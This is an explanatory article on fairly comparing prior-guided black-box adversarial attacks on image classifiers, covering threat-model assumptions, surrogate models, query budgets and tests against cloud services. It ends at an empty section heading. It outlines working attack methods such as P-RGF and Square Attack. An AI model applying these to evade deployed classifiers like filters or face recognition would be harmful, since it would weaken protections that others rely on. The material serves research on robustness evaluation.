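# Fair comparison and threat-model assumptions in evaluating prior-guided black-box attacks

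## What is a prior-guided black-box attack, and how is it scored?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each possible class. Small changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to see, can give a wrong class the highest score. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and a procedure for finding one an attack. They use attacks to measure how easily a classifier can be fooled and to test defences.

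In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the weights or gradients of the classifier under attack, called the target model, and learns about it only by sending inputs and reading the outputs. Each input that the target model classifies is one target query. A prior-guided black-box attack also uses a prior, which is knowledge the attacker obtained before querying the target about the image in question. The prior usually comes from a surrogate model, a second classifier that the attacker has full access to and uses to guess how the target behaves. Evaluating the surrogate is a local query, which takes computing time but no access to the target. Papers in this field rank attacks mainly by how often they succeed and how few target queries they need.

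### Adversarial examples and their limits

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, set out the usual definition. Start from a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$. An adversarial example $x^*$ has to stay close to the original, $\|x^*-x\|_p \le \epsilon$, and the target has to misclassify it. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit, and $p$ names the way of measuring distance. Two measures are common:

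- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. With values scaled from 0 to 1, a frequent limit is 0.05, so that no red, green or blue value may move by more than a twentieth of its range.
- The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. An attack under an L2 limit may alter a few pixels strongly if it leaves the rest nearly alone.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the target model outputs any class other than $y$. A targeted attack must make it output one particular class, which is much harder with a surrogate alone. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tested this on five classifiers for ImageNet, the field's standard test collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Untargeted examples made on one classifier often fooled the others, but targeted examples produced the intended class on another classifier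 in at most 4% of cases.

### What the attacker gets back

A transfer attack creates the adversarial example entirely on surrogate models and then sends it to the target. It needs no feedback from the target, but without feedback it cannot correct the example when following the surrogate's gradient produces one that doesn't fool the target.

Score-based attacks query the target repeatedly and use the class scores it returns, while label-only (or "decision-based") attacks receive only the winning class. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), powerful score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries where label-only attacks require thousands. Prior-guided attacks, as the term is used here, combine a prior with returned scores. In *SoK*, a survey that sorts 164 attacks by what they assume about the attacker's knowledge, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) call attacks that use both surrogates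 and target queries "hybrid attacks".

Scores are valuable because they show progress before the label changes. A typical score-based attack tracks the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the margin falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the model still classifies the input correctly, but the attacker can tell that the changes are helping. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines success as a negative margin reached within a fixed number of queries.

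### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker with full access would compute the gradient, which is the direction in pixel space that raises the target's error fastest, and move the picture along it. Without that access the attacker can still measure slopes. Let $J(x)$ be a loss computed from the returned scores that grows as the target loses confidence in the correct class. Nudge the picture by a small distance $\sigma$ in some direction $u$ of length 1, query the target, and compare:

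$$\frac{J(x+\sigma u)-J(x)}{\sigma}\approx u^{\top}\nabla J(x)$$

The finite-difference method can recover the whole gradient by measuring the slope along every pixel value separately, but this takes a prohibitive number of queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, calculated that a single gradient of Inception-v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, would require 268,204 queries, one for each of its 268,203 input values and one for the unperturbed picture.

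Fortunately for the attacker, a poor estimate will do. Ilyas and colleagues set the sign of a random fifth of the gradient's coordinates correctly and chose the remaining signs at random. A single step in the resulting direction, at an L-infinity limit of 0.05, still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. (Random signs are right half the time, so about 60% of all signs were correct in that test.)

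The standard economy is therefore to measure slopes along a modest number $q$ of random directions $u_1,\dots,u_q$ and average them:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{J(x+\sigma u_i)-J(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i$$

The attacker moves the picture a little along $\hat g$, pulls it back inside the perturbation limit if needed, and repeats. Each step uses $q+1$ target queries, one per direction and one for the current picture. With $q=50$, each step takes 51 queries, so 10,000 queries allow about 196 steps. Some variants query the target on both sides of the picture, which takes two queries per direction. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) lists an estimator from this family as still in wide use.

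### Tilting the directions toward a surrogate

Random directions are wasteful because nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the gradient. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, proposed to draw them closer to a direction that the attacker has some reason to trust. Their method, P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free), computes the surrogate's gradient at the current picture, scales it to length 1, and calls it $v$. It then builds each direction as

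$$u_i=\sqrt{\lambda}\;v+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\;\overline{(I-vv^{\top})\,\xi_i}$$

where $\xi_i$ is a random direction. The matrix $I-vv^{\top}$ removes the part of $\xi_i$ that lies along $v$, and the bar rescales what remains to length 1. The rest of the procedure stays as before: query the target along each $u_i$ and average the slopes. Since all the directions share a component along $v$, the contributions along $v$ add up in the average, while the random remainders largely cancel.

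The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attack relies on the surrogate. At $\lambda=1$ it follows the surrogate's gradient outright. The best value depends on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's (1 when they coincide, 0 when they are at right angles). For a picture with $d$ pixel values, Cheng and colleagues derived

$$\lambda^*=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \alpha^2\le\dfrac{1}{d+2q-2}\\[8pt]\dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\left(\alpha^2(d+2q-2)-1\right)}{2\alpha^2dq-\alpha^4d(d+2q-2)-1} & \text{in between}\\[8pt]1 & \text{if } \alpha^2\ge\dfrac{2q-1}{d+2q-2}\end{cases}$$

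The attacker does not know $\alpha$ and has to use a few queries to estimate it. One query along $v$ gives the slope in the surrogate's direction. Ten queries along fresh random directions give the overall steepness of the loss, and P-RGF repeats these only every tenth step because the steepness changes slowly. With $q=50$, an ordinary step therefore takes about 52 target queries and every tenth step about 62. When $\lambda^*$ is 1, the method skips the 50 directional queries.

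Cheng and colleagues compared P-RGF with the same estimator without a prior on 1,000 ImageNet images. Each attack was allowed at most 10,000 queries and had a limit on the L2 norm of its perturbation. They used ResNet-152, another ImageNet classifier, as the surrogate, and averaged the query counts over successful attacks only.

| Target model | Success, no prior | Queries, no prior | Success, P-RGF | Queries, P-RGF |
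|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 97.7% | 1,309 | 98.1% | 745 |
| VGG-16 | 99.8% | 749 | 99.6% | 331 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 673 | 99.6% | 265 |

This comparison measures fairly cleanly what one surrogate contributes, because the estimator and update rule stay the same and success rates barely differ. The saving is largest on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family of networks as the surrogate, but three targets are too few to establish that this is the cause. The choice of weight also mattered. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, the mean on ResNet-50 was 635, hardly better than with no prior.

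### What a prior is worth in queries

Theory allows a rough price for the surrogate's gradient. The natural currency is the squared cosine between the attacker's estimate and the true gradient, since the progress that a single well-chosen step guarantees on a smooth loss is proportional to it. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, showed that $q$ random directions at right angles to one another give an expected squared cosine of

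$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2]=\frac{q}{d}$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $d=224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ values. Suppose that the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's, an angle of about 84 degrees. Its squared cosine is 0.01. To match it with random directions the attacker needs

$$q=0.01\times150{,}528\approx1{,}505$$

target queries, and needs them again at every step, whereas the surrogate supplies a fresh gradient each time for one local computation. Cheng, Wu and Zhu also give the value of using both together. If the prior has squared cosine $D$, then adding $q$ random directions raises the expected figure to $D+\frac{q}{d-1}(1-D)$. Fifty directions alone yield about 0.00033. Fifty directions plus this surrogate yield about 0.0103, some thirty times as much, and almost all of it comes from the surrogate.

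The calculation assumes that one query reveals the exact slope along a direction, which is true only in the limit of very small steps. If the loss's gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, a step of length $\mu$ causes an error of up to $\frac{1}{2}L\mu$ in the slope. The attacker cannot shrink the step indefinitely because, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, limited numerical precision and noise make very small differences unreliable. The calculation also doesn't count the query for the unperturbed picture.

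The cosine of 0.1 is only illustrative and may be too high. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* found the gradients of different ImageNet classifiers to be almost orthogonal. With a cosine of 0.02, the same arithmetic would make the surrogate's gradient worth about 60 queries per step. In so many dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.0026, so a cosine of 0.02 is still nearly eight times better than chance.

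Under P-RGF's formula, too, a little similarity is enough to make the surrogate useful. For $d=150{,}528$ and $q=50$, the method stops using random directions once the cosine reaches about 0.026, so at the example's 0.1 it would follow the surrogate alone. At 0.02 the best weight is about 0.025, a mild tilt toward the surrogate. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the surrogate's gradient helped most at the beginning of an attack and became less useful as the picture moved away from the original.

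### Other priors, and an attack without a surrogate

Surrogate gradients are the simplest kind of prior. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) picks one of several surrogates at random at each step and searches along its gradient, using two queries to the target per step. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) instead uses the surrogate's whole loss function as an initial estimate of the target's.

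A trained generator is a network that narrows the search because it has learned what successful perturbations or plausible pictures look like. According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), the attacker in CG-Attack learns a distribution of perturbations from surrogate models, carries over some of the distribution's parameters, and adjusts the rest by querying the target. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) perturbs the picture while a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, reconstructs it.

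Meta-learned attackers train on many surrogate models so they can adapt to an unfamiliar target after a few queries. Du and colleagues introduced one in *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

A refitted surrogate is a local model that the attacker retrains, before or during the attack, using the target's outputs so that it imitates the target more closely. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) takes a related approach, keeping the surrogates fixed and using the target's outputs to adjust the weight of each one in the ensemble.

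Some useful prior knowledge requires no other model. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so an attack can change blocks of pixels together. In the ResNet-50 experiment above, this technique alone cut the mean number of queries from 673 to 429.

The usual baseline without a surrogate is Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built on plain random search. It estimates no gradient. Under an L-infinity limit it works as follows:

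1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted up or down by the full $\epsilon$ in every colour channel.
2. Choose a square at a random position and set the perturbation inside it to plus or minus $\epsilon$, with one sign per colour channel.
3. Query the target. If the margin has fallen, keep the square; otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the target errs or the queries run out.

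On a 224 by 224 image, Square Attack's first squares are about 50 pixels wide, and each trial uses one target query. At an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on every test image that the network had originally classified correctly. It needed a mean of 73 queries, compared with 129 for the best earlier attack tested. Six years later, *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) still described Square Attack as a state-of-the-art score-based method.

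### Success rates and query counts

The usual score consists of four numbers. The query budget is the number of target queries, often 10,000, after which an attack on a picture counts as failed. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked pictures for which the attack reaches its goal within the query budget and the perturbation limit. Many papers report its complement, the failure rate. The average query number (AQN) is the mean number of target queries per picture, which many papers compute over successful attacks only.

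The fourth number is the median, the query count that was enough for half of those pictures. It can be far below the mean because a few difficult pictures take thousands of queries. Yan and colleagues reported both for this reason. On Inception-v3, their attack had a mean of 462 and a median of 96. Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was 1, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures.

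These counts should be in queries rather than iterations, because one iteration may use a single query in one attack and 52 in another. They also depend on the perturbation limit, since an attack allowed a larger perturbation should need fewer queries, whatever its merits. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a mean of 616 queries for Square Attack on ResNet-50 under an L2 limit of 5, more than twice the 265 of P-RGF. But P-RGF's experiments set the L2 limit at $\sqrt{0.001\,d}$, or 12.3 for a 224 by 224 picture, which is about two and a half times as large.

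Papers state their perturbation limits, so readers can see when these differ. The query count, however, measures only how often an attack queried the target, not what the attacker already had. Andriushchenko and colleagues objected that the query savings from substitute models do not account for the computation spent training them, which is considerable for ImageNet. Suya and colleagues found papers claiming that a new attack beat older ones when the new attack assumed more attacker knowledge. The Subspace Attack results include an example. The attack averaged 462 queries on Inception-v3, compared with 887 for the attack of Ilyas and colleagues, but it used a set of ResNets as surrogates while the other attack had none. The gap of 425 queries therefore reflects both the search method and the ResNets, and the query count cannot show how much each contributed.

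## What do these attacks assume the attacker has, and do real services fit?

Comparing attacks fairly requires listing what each attacker had before the first query. Suya and colleagues did this for the 164 attacks in their survey, presented in 2024 at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. Earlier surveys had grouped attacks by technique and compared published results across incompatible settings. The new taxonomy groups them by the attacker's query access, the detail of the target's answers, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's data. Pretrained models, which anyone can download, have their own subdivision.

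### The four axes

Query access has two levels. Without interactive access, the attacker can send the target only the finished adversarial example. A malware writer, for instance, may be unable to test drafts on the victim's filter. With interactive access, the attacker can query the target and use each answer to choose the next input. Limits on these queries vary widely. Some services cap the number of queries or charge for each one. A target may also run on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor that hides the weights but doesn't limit queries.

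The detail of the answers matters only to an attacker with interactive access. It has three levels:

- Hard-label feedback is the winning class alone, such as "match" or "no match" from a face-recognition system.
- Top-k feedback contains the scores of the $k$ highest-scoring classes, where $k$ is at least 1 and smaller than the number of classes $N$.
- A complete confidence vector contains the scores of all $N$ classes.

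Even top-1 feedback is more informative than a hard label, because it includes the top class's score. Suya and colleagues consider top-k feedback the most likely case for commercial services. Google's image-recognition service, Cloud Vision, chooses among tens of thousands of labels, and few honest customers would want a score for each. Clarifai's models return scores for at most 200 classes.

Data quality describes how closely the attacker's auxiliary data, meaning any images available for training or tuning, resembles the target's training data. The two datasets may have similar images, similar classes, or both.

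- No overlap means that neither the pictures nor the classes correspond. This is the level Suya and colleagues consider closest to commercial services, whose training data is usually secret.
- Partial overlap means that some of the pictures or classes correspond, for example because the target's owner trained it partly on public datasets.
- Complete overlap means that the attacker has the target's training set or other samples from the same distribution, with the same classes.

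These levels refer to distributions, so two sets of photographs collected the same way and labelled with the same classes overlap completely even if they share no pictures. A test is closed-set if the surrogate and target share both distribution and classes, and open-set if they differ.

Suya and colleagues class an attacker's data as either sufficient or insufficient for training a model that helps the attack. They suggest that an attacker could call the data sufficient if a classifier trained on it comes within some chosen margin of the target's accuracy, but they don't fix the margin, so two readers could classify the same attack differently. They count only the data available at the start, because an attacker can acquire more during the attack. For example, an attacker with enough queries can have the target label artificial images and train a copy on the results. One such method uses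 at least 4 million queries on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images.

### What a downloaded model brings with it

Suppose the target and the ResNet-152 that an attacker downloads were both trained on ImageNet. The attacker has none of the images but benefits from the data someone else gathered and the training they paid for. Because the ResNet's weights were fitted to those images, its gradients reflect the patterns that separate the target's 1,000 classes, and each of its outputs corresponds to one of the target's.

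Suya and colleagues therefore record the quantity of such an attacker's initial data as zero, but they judge the data's quality by what the downloaded model was trained on. In this example the overlap is complete. If the target instead sorted medical scans into diagnoses, the same download would bring little or no overlap. A paper can truthfully state that its attack needs no training images and still depend on the most favourable level of data quality.

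The table shows where the taxonomy places seven attacks that recur in published comparisons. Of these, ODS-RGF (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) feeds varied gradient directions from surrogate models into the random-direction estimator that P-RGF also uses. BASES is the ensemble-search attack described earlier. Simulator Attack (Ma, Chen and Yong, 2021), like the meta-learned attacker of Du and colleagues, trains a network on local models before fine-tuning it with the target's outputs.

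| Attack | Interactive queries | Feedback | Data overlap | Initial data | Pretrained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Yes | All scores | None | None | No |
| P-RGF | Yes | All scores | Complete | None | Yes |
| Subspace Attack | Yes | All scores | Complete | None | Yes |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | All scores | Complete | None | Yes |
| BASES | Yes | All scores | Complete | None | Yes, reweighted during the attack |
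| Meta Attack | Yes | All scores | Complete | Sufficient | The attacker can train them |
| Simulator Attack | Yes | All scores | Complete | Sufficient | The attacker can train them |

"None" in the initial data column counts as "insufficient". For Square Attack, "none" under data overlap is just a convention, because the attack uses no data and there is no data quality to assess.

Comparing Square Attack with an attack from any other row gives one side an advantage before the first query. Attacks with identical rows can be unequal too, because the taxonomy has no axis for the number of surrogates or for their resemblance to the target's architecture. In their published experiments, for example, P-RGF had one surrogate, Subspace Attack had several and ODS-RGF had four.

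### Half of the combinations are empty

There are 24 combinations of four kinds of access (no queries, or queries with one of the three kinds of feedback), three levels of overlap and two levels of quantity. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them.

Eight of the empty cells concern attackers who have plenty of data that overlaps with the target's only partly or not at all. No attack in the survey was designed for this situation, with or without queries. Yet Suya and colleagues point out that it is perhaps the most realistic one, since anyone can collect many roughly similar pictures from the internet while the target's training distribution stays private. For example, someone attacking a medical image classifier could use ImageNet. Conversely, someone attacking a face-recognition system may obtain a handful of pictures taken with the same camera against the same background,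 but is unlikely to get thousands.

The survey lists only one kind of attack that uses complete scores and needs just a small amount of partly overlapping data, a trained generator that improves Square Attack. All six surrogate-based attacks in the table assume complete overlap, so their published query savings come from the setting where a surrogate should help most. Those savings can shrink when the data differ.

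The top-k column has five empty cells out of six. Its only entry is a variant of NES (natural evolution strategies, a method that estimates gradients from random directions) from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). The survey seems to omit at least one other candidate. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) describes attacks that use ensembles of surrogates against "partial-information" services, which usually means services that return only the top scores. These attacks matched the success of gradient-estimation attacks with up to a thousand times fewer queries. So prior-guided attacks on top-k services exist, but few researchers have studied them.

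### When an attack with less information wins

Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to test whether a method that works well with complete scores also works with top-k feedback. They ran targeted attacks, with a limit of 100,000 queries, against a target that returned only the top class and its score. The attackers had no auxiliary data or surrogate models.

This feedback makes a targeted attack difficult. The ordinary Square Attack keeps a change if the returned scores show progress, but a targeted attacker wants to raise the score of one particular class, and that score is hidden unless the class is already on top. Label-only attacks get around this, typically by starting from a picture that the target already assigns to the desired class and then reducing its distance from the original, checking that the label stays the same. The adapted Square Attack builds on the NES variant, with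 substantial changes. A third attack, SignFlip, keeps the desired class on top throughout and ignores the score.

The adapted Square Attack clearly outperformed the NES variant as the number of queries grew, and its success rate exceeded 30%. This was a new state of the art by the usual standard, which is to beat the best earlier attack in the same setting. But SignFlip, which used only the label, did better over most of the query range.

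An attacker who receives the top score can always discard it and run SignFlip, so the result shows only that neither of the two attacks built for top-k feedback made good use of the score. Suya and colleagues suspect that using it better could help a lot. At a limit of 10,000 queries, they put the best label-only attack at 20% success and attacks with complete scores close to 100%, and one would expect top-k feedback to allow something in between. They found in preliminary attempts that building the score into a label-only attack is not straightforward.

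A fair comparison includes every attack that can run on the permitted resources or fewer. If the experiment had included only attacks designed for exactly the same feedback, it would have excluded SignFlip and hidden the weakness of the other two attacks.

### What practitioners report about access

The taxonomy describes what researchers assume. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence about actual systems. It reports an anonymous survey, run from April to July 2023, that asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could see or do. The survey covered AI systems of every kind, so its figures describe image classifiers only indirectly.

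Of the participants, 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that it was public. Assuming complete overlap between the attacker's data and the training data therefore seems generous to the attacker, but a closed training set can still contain public material. Among participants with inaccessible training data, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, while about 17% took more than half of their data from such sources. An attacker could collect data from the same sources, perhaps in large quantities, and obtain partial overlap. Suya and colleagues found no attacks that combine partial overlap with a large quantity of data.

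Defenders often use pretrained models too. Of Grosse and colleagues' participants, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models on their own data. An attacker who guesses the original model could download it and use it as a surrogate. Grosse and colleagues didn't test whether such a surrogate would help, but because fine-tuning is this common, assuming that an attacker has a related pretrained model is easier to defend than assuming access to the training set.

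About a third of the participants (32.8%) allowed outsiders to submit inputs and see the outputs. A quarter (25.1%) allowed no access to inputs, outputs, weights or training data. Another 7.4% accepted inputs without showing the outputs, which permits a transfer attack but not one that relies on scores.

Grosse and colleagues then compared the permitted number of queries with the smallest numbers reported in 11 papers on black-box attacks. They took the reported numbers from an earlier survey and did not separate targeted from untargeted attacks, or score-based from label-based ones.

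| Number of queries | Participants allowing it | Attack papers needing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that access is close to all-or-nothing and that most research focuses on intermediate levels of access that rarely occur in practice. They recommend developing attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

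The mismatch is smaller than it first appears in the table, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher. The relevant rows add up to 24.1% of participants who would allow that many queries, slightly more than half of the 44.4% who reported allowing any. For the customary budget of 10,000 queries, the share of all participants is between 16.7% and 24.1%, depending on where the limits in the 1,000 to 100,000 range fall.

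The tightest limits would change which attacks are usable. With 50 random directions per step, P-RGF's first two steps take about 114 queries, so a limit of 100 would stop it during the second step. It could avoid this only if the surrogate were good enough for it to skip the random directions. Square Attack's mean of 73 queries on ResNet-50 is below that limit, but some images needed far more.

Systems in the survey also tended to have smaller inputs than ImageNet classifiers. More than half of participants reported between 10 and 1,000 features per input. For an input with 1,000 values, a surrogate gradient with the cosine of 0.1 assumed earlier would be worth about 10 queries per step, compared with 1,505 for an ImageNet input. A ranking based on ImageNet may therefore overstate the value of a surrogate for many systems in use, even if the attacker has excellent data.

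Most of the survey's participants worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and its estimated margin of error is about six percentage points. The questionnaire counted clients, like employees, as insiders, so an attacker who can become a customer may have more access than the figures for outsiders show. Grosse and colleagues had planned to ask whether systems withhold confidence scores, but dropped the question after trial runs because it was too specific for such a varied group. The survey therefore can't show how often a score-based attack would receive the scores it needs.

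### Do the exact pixels reach the model?

Nearly all of these experiments also assume that the attacker can pass an array of numbers directly to the network, as a researcher can when the network runs on the same computer. None of the four axes covers this assumption. A customer of a cloud service instead uploads an image file, which the service decodes and resizes before classifying it.

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Distributed Black-box Attack*, examined what this difference does to published results. A version of their work appeared at an ICLR workshop under the title *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025). They identify three mistakes in earlier evaluations, including those of Square Attack and of Bandits, the attack that Ilyas and colleagues introduced in *Prior Convictions*:

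- Some evaluations add the perturbation to raw pixel values, although services such as Google Cloud Vision and its competitor Imagga accept JPEG files. JPEG compression discards detail and can remove part of the perturbation.
- Some attacks send impossible pictures. While estimating gradients, Bandits does not confine pixel values to the range from 0 to 255, and a real service would reject a picture with values outside it.
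- Some evaluations apply the perturbation after resizing. This assumes that the attacker knows the input size of the hidden model, and it also makes the search easier, because the resized picture has fewer pixels than the original.

Rounding alone can be a serious problem for attacks that estimate gradients from small differences. Take a picture with 150,528 values between 0 and 1 and move it a distance of 0.1 in a random direction. A typical value changes by

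$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx 0.00026$$

while neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are $1/255\approx0.0039$ apart. The change is about a fifteenth of one level. If the starting picture is an ordinary photograph, saving the result with whole brightness levels restores the original, and the query reveals nothing about the slope. The attacker can take a larger step only at the cost of a less accurate slope. Square Attack has less to fear from rounding, since it shifts values by the full perturbation limit. At a limit of 0.05 that is almost 13 levels, although JPEG compression may still weaken the pattern.

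For their own tests, Wu and colleagues built DeepAPI, an open-source classification service running on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It offers three standard ImageNet networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. They ran Square Attack, Bandits and SimBA (which changes one randomly chosen pixel at a time) on 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class, with at most 1,000 queries per image and an L-infinity limit of 0.05.

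They report significantly lower success rates against cloud services than against local models, but the size of the gap is hard to determine because they plot it without stating percentages. The only success rate they state in the text is for SimBA, which succeeded on only about 5% of images in both settings. SimBA was too weak to show a difference, since most of its attempts used up all 1,000 queries.

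DeepAPI's networks are public and familiar, which makes it a useful test of encoding and preprocessing but a poor stand-in for a proprietary model. None of the three attacks used a surrogate, so the experiment didn't test whether prior-guided attacks lose less than attacks that depend entirely on measured differences. They might, because a surrogate's gradient is computed locally, where the service's rounding can't affect it.

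Wu and colleagues also timed queries to Google Cloud Vision, Imagga and DeepAPI. A single query took 447 milliseconds on Google's service and 1,688 on Imagga's, so 10,000 queries in sequence would take about 74 minutes on Google's and 4.7 hours on Imagga's. Sending 20 queries at once cut Google's average to 56 milliseconds per query, but Imagga's only to 1,099. An attack benefits from this only if it can choose several queries before seeing any of their answers. P-RGF can send its 50 random directions together. The original Square Attack has to wait for an answer after every square, so the researchers redesigned it to test squares in batches. Their parallel versions reduced attack times by a factor of about five. Two attacks with the same query count can therefore take very different amounts of time against the same service.

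Other researchers have fooled commercial services directly. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* reports a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, and *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* reports another, a proof of concept that used surrogates and took about 400 queries. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019), attacks that needed no knowledge of the model evaded image detectors on major cloud platforms with success rates approaching 100%. These results are all at least seven years old, and the providers may have changed their models since. The results show that commercial services were vulnerable to some attacks, but they don't contradict the gap that Wu and colleagues found, because that gap is the difference between the same attack's success on a local network and on a service.

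### The case for assuming a strong attacker

Unusual assumptions can be useful for testing a defence. The tester may deliberately give the attacker complete scores, surrogates trained on the target's own data and thousands of queries. If no attacker with all these resources can fool the classifier, no attacker with fewer can either, because the stronger attacker could leave the extra resources unused.

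There are also practical reasons for this approach. An enclave allows unlimited queries, and 15.6% of the participants in the survey by Grosse and colleagues said that their systems do too. Participants could report only the access they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues note that actual threat levels may be higher. An owner may also wrongly believe that the training data is secret, or may later raise a query limit for commercial reasons. Grosse and colleagues, however, advise researchers against relying on unlimited access, because owners who currently set no limit can easily add one.

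The worst-case argument holds for the best possible attacker with given resources, but not for any particular attack. In the top-k experiment, a classifier could have withstood the adapted Square Attack on a picture but failed against SignFlip, which used less information. A worst-case test therefore has to include strong attacks from more restrictive settings. Success under generous assumptions also does not show that an attack would work on an ordinary commercial service, where the scores may be incomplete, the data unfamiliar and the pictures compressed.

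For ranking attacks, the argument supports giving generous resources to all of them. It doesn't justify giving ImageNet surrogates to ODS-RGF but not to Square Attack, which performed better than ODS-RGF when Suya and colleagues gave both the same surrogates.

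## How much does training the surrogate on the target's data help?

Giving every attack the same surrogates removes one source of unfairness, but the surrogates can still be unrealistically good. In most published experiments, they are public models trained on the same images as the target. Researchers who reduced this overlap usually found the surrogates less useful. In one set of tests, an attack with no surrogate then outperformed two that had needed fewer queries before the overlap was reduced.

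### What surrogate and target usually share

For experiments on ImageNet, researchers typically download several classifiers that others trained on the ImageNet training set, then pick one as the target and use some of the rest as surrogates. For example, *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) attacked a ResNet-50 with four such surrogates. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the target and surrogates usually share a training set too. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CG-Attack, trained four networks on the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 pictures in ten classes and attacked each with the other three as surrogates.

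This attacker supposedly knows nothing about the target model, yet has its exact training data and classes. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, consider that unrealistic for many applications. They expect real attackers to know more about the type of model than about its training data, because companies often publish the kinds of models they use but rarely share labelled data.

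Surrogate and target may have four things in common, and each could make their gradients more alike:

- **Training images.** Networks that fit the same pictures can learn the same accidental patterns, such as a background colour that happens to be common in one class.
- **Data distribution.** Pictures collected in the same way contain the same regularities even if no picture appears twice, and both networks learn to rely on the ones that predict the class.
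- **Label set.** The gradient depends on which classes the network has to tell apart.
- **Training recipe.** The architecture, input size and preprocessing influence which patterns a network learns most easily.

The margin between the correct class and its closest rival shows the effect of the label set most clearly. Suppose the picture shows a beagle and the surrogate gives its second-highest score to foxhound. The surrogate's gradient points toward the boundary between these two breeds. If the target has no foxhound class, it has no such boundary, and changing the picture in that direction may achieve little. The attacker cannot compute this margin at all if the surrogate has no beagle class.

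These mechanisms are plausible, but Richards and colleagues knew of no theory that covers adversarial examples and mismatched training data together. How much each kind of sharing matters therefore has to be settled by experiment. Experiments do at least show that a surrogate needs some relevant training. Tashiro and colleagues found that directions computed on a trained VGG-19 spread the outputs of a ResNet-50 about ten times as widely as random directions did. This advantage disappeared when they used random networks as surrogates.

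### A second route for the data: trained generators

An attack can also benefit from the target's data through a generator. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, introduced an attack of this kind called TREMBA. Its generator has an encoder, which compresses the picture into a short list of numbers $z$, and a decoder $D$, which turns $z$ into a perturbation:

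$$\delta=\epsilon\tanh(D(z))$$

The function $\tanh$ has outputs between −1 and 1, so the perturbation never exceeds the L-infinity limit. Before the attack, Huang and Zhang train the generator to produce perturbations that fool the surrogates. During the attack, they keep the decoder fixed and search for a better $z$, using NES to estimate gradients from the target's scores. The search is easier because $z$ has far fewer dimensions than the image.

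For ImageNet, Huang and Zhang trained the generator on 49,000 of the 50,000 validation images and kept the other 1,000 for testing attacks. The surrogates and targets were downloaded ImageNet models. TREMBA therefore benefited from the target's training data through the surrogates, and from another 49,000 labelled images from the same source through the generator. P-RGF can use the same surrogates without the extra images, so TREMBA still has more data when both attacks are given the same surrogates.

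For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the generator was trained on the entire training set. Against one of the three targets, TREMBA needed a mean of 1,064 queries, while NES, which used no surrogate, needed 4,380. Both succeeded on about 98% of images. P-RGF succeeded on only 68.5% of images against the same target, and it did worse than NES on all three. Overlapping data therefore does not guarantee that a surrogate will help, because the result also depends on how the attack uses the surrogate.

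### Training the surrogates on fewer, separate pictures

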